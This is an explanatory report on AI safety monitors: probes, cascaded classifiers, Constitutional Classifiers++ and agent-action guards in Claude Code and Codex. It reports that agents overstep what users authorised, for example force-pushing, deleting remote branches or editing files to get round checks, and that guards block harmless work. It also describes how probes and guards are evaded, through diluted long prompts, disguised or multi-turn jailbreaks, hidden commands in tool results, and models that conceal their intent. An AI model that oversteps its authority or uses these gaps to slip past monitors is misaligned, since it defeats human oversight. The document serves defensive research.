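An operator can also run many probes at once, each looking for a different problem. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers together on a model's internal features, and the serving software kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. The classifiers averaged about 80% accuracy over 24 tasks, so the result is stronger evidence that such checks slow serving only slightly than that they are accurate enough to act on alone.

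### How probes compare with separate guards

Separate guards can be expensive even when they are much smaller than the main model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost. They looked for cheaper ways to detect prompts that seek help with biological weapons, using a training set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful.

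Their best probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that would add 2% to the main model's compute. They also tried retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier, reusing the computation from the layers below it. This did slightly better than a separate classifier that would add 25%. For illustration, they put the added compute at 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer, because the true figures depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models.

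How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens made a large difference. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study. As with averaging over chunks, the harmful part of a long prompt has little effect on the result. The better probe kept a moving average:

average at token t = 0.5 × score at token t + 0.5 × average at token t − 1

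The highest value this average reached anywhere in the prompt became the final score, so later harmless text could not lower it.

Using the probe or the retrained layer as the first check in a cascade cut the cost of running the largest classifier more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. Some cascades outperformed the largest classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to the two classifiers making different mistakes, so the first one screened out more false alarms than real attacks. But nobody had yet attacked these probes directly. The red-teamers, who look for ways past a system's safeguards, had written their prompts to defeat other classifiers.

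### From Constitutional Classifiers to Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were two guards, one for prompts and one for responses. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules that might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making restricted chemicals. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to compute costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

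Checking prompts and responses separately could miss attacks in which each looked harmless on its own. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question across a long program and ask the model to put them together, or have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings". Splitting an agent session into chunks creates the same weakness.

Cunningham and colleagues closed much of this gap in Constitutional Classifiers++ with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the response in the context of that prompt as the model writes. To test it, they paid red-teamers to seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced detailed answers to more than five of them.

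Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a version of the older system, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, although two cases are too few to measure it precisely. It also needed 50% more compute.

To reduce compute, the researchers first put a smaller text classifier in front of a newer exchange classifier. The smaller classifier was about a third of the size and escalated roughly 10% of exchanges. By the formula above, it should account for 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the compute, which matches the share they report. Total compute fell 5.4-fold compared with the original exchange classifier, but the newer classifier alone would have given a threefold reduction, so the cascade was responsible for only part of the drop. Most of the remaining compute went to the smaller classifier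 because it ran on every exchange, and a probe could do that job with almost no compute.

### Training a probe to score every token

The probe has to classify an exchange while the model is still writing, but each training example had one label for the whole exchange. Labeling every token of a harmful exchange as harmful would train the probe to flag harmless openings. The Qwen team solved a similar problem by locating the point where each response became harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead changed how much each token counts in training.

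They first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't set it off. They then gave the averaged score at each position, z_t, a weight in the training loss:

weight of position t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Training gives the most weight to high-scoring positions. A harmless opening in a harmful exchange has a low score and so gets little weight, which means training doesn't push the probe to flag it. If a position in a harmless exchange scores high, that is a false alarm, and its large weight leads to a strong correction. Once the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token average, so the software stores only one number between tokens.

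The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The researchers shortened the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how the probe would perform on much longer sessions.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' scores matched each other, so the probe apparently detects signs that text classifiers miss.

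### The production system

In the final version, the probe screens every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score therefore still counts in the final decision. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 4 and the classifier gives it −2, the combined score is 1.3, still positive. An attacker who gets past the threshold for escalation has to bring down the combined score, not just fool the classifier.

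The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is shown relative to the first design, which is their own version of the 2025 system.

| Design | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
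| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, and about 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic estimates that its total overhead would be roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the other figures, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% overhead is 0.8%, although the models differ.

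The researchers measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges were ultimately flagged.

The new rate is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, but the probe doesn't explain most of the drop. The researchers' version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two exchange-classifier designs without a probe refused slightly less than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit is that it uses little compute.

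The combined system also remained robust under red-teaming. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, an attack that would get all eight questions answered in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. Cunningham and colleagues had warned in 2025 that probes might be easier to defeat, partly because they are built into the model under attack. The new result is reassuring for the combined system, but it doesn't show how robust the probe would be alone.

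The overhead can be this low because the guard runs only on escalated traffic. If a probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to a guard that costs 25% as much as the main model, the guard adds 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.4%, to the main model's cost. The illustrative 0.1% for the probe brings the total to about 1.5%. This assumes that escalated exchanges are no longer than the rest.

### Would an agent session save as much?

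A cascade should remove most of the delay from a long session. If a probe escalated 5.5% of 200 steps, the agent would wait for 11 of the slower checks instead of 200. Safety Sentry takes 1.57 seconds per check, so the total wait would be about 17 seconds instead of 314.

The cost would fall less, because the guard needs the earlier transcript to judge an escalated step. The first time the probe escalates, the guard has to read the whole session so far, and each later time it has to read the text added since the last escalation. By the end, it may have read nearly the whole transcript at full price, even though it checked only 11 steps.

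For the 200-step session in the cost calculations above, with 500 tokens per step and Claude Opus 5.5 as the guard, checking every step with caching would cost about $2.49. Eleven evenly spaced checks would cost about 60 cents if the cache stayed available between them. That is a fourfold saving, much smaller than the 18-fold saving one would expect from the escalation rate alone.

The 5.5% rate may not hold for agents either. OpenAI's monitoring system for agents is also a cascade, but its estimated overhead is about 20%, probably in part because its second stage examines whole sequences of actions. Anthropic's 1% is therefore probably too low an estimate for monitoring agents.

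False alarms would still add up. If the system wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless steps and the errors were independent, about 10% of harmless 200-step sessions would have at least one false alarm.

### Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes still work when a prompt is close to a million tokens long. They trained probes on the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts. They then ran the probes on the same long inputs used to test the prompted Gemini classifiers described earlier.

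The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score 5 each and all the other tokens score −1. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average score is 0.2, which is above zero. In a million-token prompt, it is −0.9988, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would score.

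An attention probe can give suspicious tokens more weight. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which turns x_j into a new list of numbers, y_j. It then computes:

score = Σ_j exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

Training sets q, which determines how much a token counts, and v, which determines how harmful it appears. The full probe adds up the results of several such calculations, called heads.

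The extra weight is not enough in a very long prompt. Suppose q · y_j is 5 for 100 harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. The harmful tokens get 75% of the weight in a 5,000-token prompt but less than 2% in a 900,000-token one. The guards that Chen and colleagues examined missed unsafe passages in much the same way.

Kramár and colleagues fixed this by applying the attention formula to ten tokens at a time. The window slides along the prompt, and the probe keeps the highest result:

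score = max over t of [Σ_j exp(q · y_j)(v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)], with j from t − 9 to t

Harmless text outside a window can't lower that window's score, so a harmful passage keeps its score however long the prompt becomes. The table compares this probe with others from the same study, including the moving average from the 2025 Anthropic work and a probe that keeps only each head's highest-scoring token.

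| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on short ordinary requests | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
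| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The first two probes did reasonably well on short prompts, so a developer who tested only short prompts would not have noticed the problem. Their low false alarm rates on long prompts don't show that they worked well, because the probes flagged hardly anything at that length.

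Taking a maximum solves the dilution problem but, like chunking, gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. The moving average is especially prone to false alarms because the latest four tokens account for 94% of its value. It wrongly flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the ten-token window. The window does better partly because its score depends on several tokens together, although it also has a small neural network, which the moving-average probe lacks.

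Training on long prompts also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the software has to keep moving them in and out. A developer might accept that cost for a single probe, but it is harder to justify when comparing many designs or training each probe from 100 random starting points, as Kramár and colleagues did.

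AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, also tried about 2,500 probe designs. It produced a similar method of keeping the highest scores. Its best probe, trained only on short and multi-turn examples, missed 4.8% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the long ordinary requests.

### When the probe asks a larger model

Kramár and colleagues' cascade lets the probe decide the clear cases by itself. It uses two thresholds:

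- Below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
- Above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
- Between them, a prompted Gemini model decides.

Unlike in Anthropic's design, a very high probe score can flag a prompt without a check by the larger model. This further reduces calls to the larger model, but means it can't correct the probe when a very high score is wrong.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers started with the larger model deciding every case. They then let the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest probe scores, starting where this added the fewest errors for each call to the larger model avoided. Sometimes this removed errors, because the probe was right where the larger model was wrong.

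The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although an appendix to the paper gives the figure as about 3%. This cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers report that a cascade could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second model gave worse results than using Flash at every level of cost.

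These rankings are uncertain because the error ranges are wide and overlap. They also depend on how the researchers weighted errors. The researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. An operator more worried about a single catastrophic miss would choose different thresholds and probably escalate more.

The probe was much weaker against attacks written to avoid detection. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite harmful requests as stories, then checked that the answers were still harmful. The ten-token probe missed 42% of these, compared with 21% for Flash. It also missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, about twice as many as Flash. A cascade helps with such attacks only when the probe's score is uncertain, because attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless are never sent to Flash.

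Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. This is compatible with Anthropic's red-teaming results. Anthropic's system also reads the response, where a disguised request is often easier to recognise. Its testers were looking for one method that worked on most of eight questions, whereas a single successful prompt counted against the Gemini probes. The Gemini results still informed a deployment, and Google now runs probes on Gemini to detect cyberattacks.

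### From prompts to agents

The best evidence that a probe-based cascade can work on agents comes from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that screens for cyberattacks. The cascade has the same basic design as Constitutional Classifiers++, but Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks.

Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, in which an agent has up to 300 turns to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, so the agent had often done a fair amount of work by then. These runs were about hacking from start to finish, so dilution was not much of a problem. Catching one dangerous command in a day of ordinary programming is harder.

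The UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester, developed a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks in a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the agent to make several malicious tool calls in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. This attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% against Claude Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards.

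The low refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++ does not apply to Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block any request that does not look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Anthropic says a later version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives, though the company still chose to block some harmless uses.

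Running a probe requires access to the main model's activations. The model's developer and anyone who hosts an open-weight model have that access, but a business that uses Claude or Gemini through an ordinary API does not. Such a business can still build a cascade from fixed rules or a small text guard. Each model also needs its own probe. When Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, it used the same text classifier but trained a separate probe.

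Developers with full access still don't know how well probes detect actions that are harmful only in context. The Anthropic and Gemini probes are meant to detect dangerous subjects, and hotel booking isn't one. An agent's activations when it books a hotel might reflect the user's earlier request for a comparison, because the agent has read it. But if the agent misunderstood the request, its activations may reflect that misunderstanding.

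An operator could direct a probe to such cases by adding an instruction at the end of the text saying what to look for. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that an added instruction to classify the input consistently improved the detection of malicious prompts. Naming the actual problem helped most when the operator could tolerate very few false alarms. An operator could, in principle, name actions that the user didn't authorise. The main model would have to process the added instruction at each check, but could reuse its existing computation for the session text. The study tested only chat-style prompts, and describes any extension to tool calls as a conjecture. Claude Code's two-stage check, by contrast, was built for agent actions.

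## What does a deployed check on agent actions show?

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented public example of a guard that checks an agent's actions before they run. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed about 6% to 17% of dangerous ones, depending on the kind of action. An outside test built on ambiguous requests found far more misses. Auto mode saves time and computation because most actions skip the check and the classifier reads only part of the session.

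When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, users were approving 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Many were also avoiding the prompts. According to Anthropic, by the summer a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

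### From a command to a verdict

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches", and the agent decides to delete several branches from the shared copy of the code on a remote server. Anthropic describes a case like this from its own incident log. Auto mode would handle the command in these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's rules for what to allow, refuse or ask about. A narrow rule, such as one that allows `npm test`, stays in force. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Suppose no rule covers the deletion.
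2. Actions that only read, such as opening a file or searching the code, normally run without a check. So do most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. The deletion fits neither description, so it goes to the classifier.
3. The classifier, a Claude Sonnet model, reads the relevant parts of the session and answers with a single token: "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it answers "no", the command runs.
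4. If it answers "yes", the same model reads the same text again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. Everything before that instruction is unchanged, so nearly all of the prompt comes from the cache. Here it should block the deletion, because the request was vague, the action is destructive and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
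5. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It could delete only the local branches or ask the user which remote ones to remove.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in the session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either of those limits. Claude Code now lets the run continue without the blocked action, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026.

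The one-token answer saves a lot of waiting. If the second stage generates 200 tokens of reasoning per command, at 50 tokens a second, it would take 33 minutes to reason about 500 harmless commands. At the rate Anthropic measured, the first stage would flag only about 43 of them, and reasoning about those would take less than three minutes.

Sub-agents need extra checks. Inside a sub-agent's conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task the main agent invents looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the sub-agent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole record of actions, in case something it read hijacked it. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the result, with a warning.

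### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions (which users keep in `CLAUDE.md`) and the agent's tool calls, except calls that only look something up, such as file reads. It doesn't receive the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might wrongly write that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, or that a server is certainly its own. Leaving out tool results keeps hidden commands away from the classifier. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't read the page, but it can still see that the user never asked for this.

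Anthropic compared this selection with two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. Giving the classifier only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

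Leaving out tool results also makes the transcript much shorter. In the session modelled earlier from production data, the 24 tool results total about 344,000 tokens. If each call takes 100 tokens, the 24 calls total 2,400. The reduction is smaller when the agent writes long files, because the call includes the text of each new file. A long conversation can still exceed the classifier's context window, and Claude Code then tries to compact it.

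The classifier mainly loses information about where the agent got the details it acts on. Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. In the earlier example of an agent that reads a confidential file and later emails a report, the classifier receives neither the file nor the call that opened it. It has to judge the email by its text, its recipient and what the user asked for.

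Anthropic has since restored small pieces of the missing context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. The classifier may block a command if its input doesn't make clear what the command would do. One default rule covers forced deletions whose target is a variable, if the classifier's input doesn't show what the variable stands for. The agent can then try again with the exact path written out.

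A restriction that the user states in conversation can be lost during a long session. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block every push until the user lifts the restriction. But it looks for that message in the transcript at each check, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it. A user who needs the restriction to last has to write it as a fixed rule.

A separate scanner checks tool results for hidden commands before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's context but still passes on the result. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner, get the agent to follow the command, and have the resulting action pass a classifier that never receives the attacker's text.

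### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
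| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, leaving a rate of 0.4%. Over 500 checks of harmless actions, that is about two false blocks, compared with 43 for the first stage alone.

The second stage also releases some dangerous actions that the first had flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

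The 17% is a rough estimate, based on nine of only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged, so it leaves out overreaches that nobody noticed.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April on a harder set of tasks. Its 128 prompts make the user's general aim clear but leave open how far the agent may go. For instance, a user might ask the agent to clear out old build files without saying whose. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised.

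Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. When the agent lacked the usual command for a job, it often got the same effect by editing the underlying files. Of the 160 actions it checked, the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues point out that their results are consistent with Anthropic's, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose and most ordinary work isn't. The results do suggest that the 17% would be higher for users who give vague instructions. They also show a drawback of letting edits skip the check, which Anthropic justified by noting that users can review edits later. The classifier now partly closes this gap when the agent commits or pushes its changes. By default, it blocks a change that would send secrets out of the project once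 the code runs.

### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers and published a comparison of auto mode with human testers. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

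The two sets of refusals overlapped heavily. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If people like these testers had reviewed every command auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Developers working on their own systems might do better than the testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own at risk. People also pay more attention to some questions than to others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This somewhat supports its advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, provided such reviews are rare enough to hold the reviewer's attention.

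The testers in the study refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is an advantage over human review, but Anthropic measured session length in prompts, not tokens. Fifty prompts about one-line commands may add only a few thousand tokens to what the classifier reads, so the flat rate doesn't show that auto mode avoids the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured in texts of tens of thousands of tokens.

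Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Some of this difference may come from how people choose between the two modes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, the manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious.

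Gusto also found that about 10% of its session transcripts included a block. False alarms alone could produce that figure, though Vorwerck presents it as evidence that the classifier is useful. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, 10% of sessions would have at least one false block if each contained 26 checks of harmless actions.

### Changes since the launch

By November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode by default on every plan. The classifier's default model had changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. In March, a clear request from the user could override a block, but some rules are now "hard" rules that no request can override. By default, these include the rule against sending private data to an outside destination.

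Claude Code originally sent a separate request to the classifier for each action, which added a round trip before the action could start. In a larger change, it can now have Anthropic's server check the action as part of the request the agent is already making, which should save some of the delay. Claude Code may refuse a command if the user's own software alters it after the review, because the verdict applied to the earlier version.

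The server-side check may not receive the same text as the original check. Anthropic describes the selection of messages and tool calls only for requests that Claude Code itself sends.

Users can also choose to have more commands checked. By default, a narrow rule such as `npm test` lets a matching command run immediately, even if the agent has added an unexpected option to it. A setting described in Anthropic's configuration guide suspends all such rules for shell commands, so nearly every shell command goes to the classifier and the agent has to wait for more checks.

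Whether users pay for the checks depends on their plan. The classifier's tokens used to count towards every user's allowance or bill. On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging for them on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It planned to do the same for business customers and API users within about a month, but according to the November documentation, separate classifier calls still count towards their token usage. When the server runs the check as part of the agent's own request, there is no separate call to count.

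### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it relies on a sandbox, a set of limits that the computer enforces on whatever the agent runs. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. A second agent, which runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews only the first agent's requests to go beyond these limits.

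Most actions need no review because they stay inside the sandbox. In a sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, this was true of 9,280. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, it would have stopped to ask 720 times. These proportions depend heavily on the sandbox, since an agent that constantly needs the network will need many more reviews.

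OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, reads a compact transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, according to the documentation page *Auto-review*. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. This reviewer could check that job abc123 belongs to the user, but an attacker's text in a tool result can also reach it.

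| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Most shell commands, network access and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Agent's visible messages | Left out | Included |
| Tool results | Left out | Relevant ones included |
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of real calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
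| When repeated blocks interrupt the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The error rates in the table don't show which product is better. Synthetic cases may be more obvious than real ones. OpenAI also treated a request as harmless if a user had approved it, although users often approve requests without understanding them. OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic cases in which hidden commands led the agent to run outside code, upload data or expose secrets. The figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

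One test ran the same attacks against both products. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which wrote 72 scenarios with hidden commands and ran each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, down from 19% when the agent had full access and no reviewer.

The test is more informative about Auto-review than about auto mode. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without any classifier (the average attack success rate was 0.09%), so auto mode had little left to prevent. Auto-review blocked or averted about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison between companies is weaker because the evaluators had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic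 published the results.

Red-teamers have gotten dangerous actions past both products, although Anthropic reports that auto mode's miss rate on one outside team's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened the classifier. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

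### What the developers don't publish

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the products. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. Ji and colleagues provide some independent confirmation, but they tested an early version of the classifier on one unusual kind of task.

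Several figures that an operator would need for long sessions are missing from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about these two checks:

- **Misses by transcript length.** Neither company reports how often its check misses a dangerous action after 10,000 tokens of transcript compared with 100,000.
- **Delay per check.** Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, mentions a possible "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay without giving numbers. OpenAI monitors the added delay but doesn't report it.
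- **Cost per session.** Neither company states how many tokens its checks use in a typical session or a very long one. Now that most Claude Code subscribers no longer pay for the classifier, they can't work this out from their usage either.
- **How often dangerous actions occur.** Without this, an operator can't turn a miss rate into an expected number of incidents.
- **Results for the current versions.** Anthropic's figures by stage are for Sonnet 4.6, and it has not published the same breakdown for Sonnet 5 or for the server-side check.
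- **Checks that fail.** Anthropic documents what happens when a conversation is too long or the server gives no verdict, but not how often either occurs.

Operators can collect some of this themselves. Codex saves its reviewer's transcripts on the user's machine, and Claude Code can log the classifier requests it sends and pass each refusal to the operator's own software. These records would show how often the checks run and what they block. Measuring misses takes much more work, because someone has to review the actions the classifier allowed and decide which it should have stopped.
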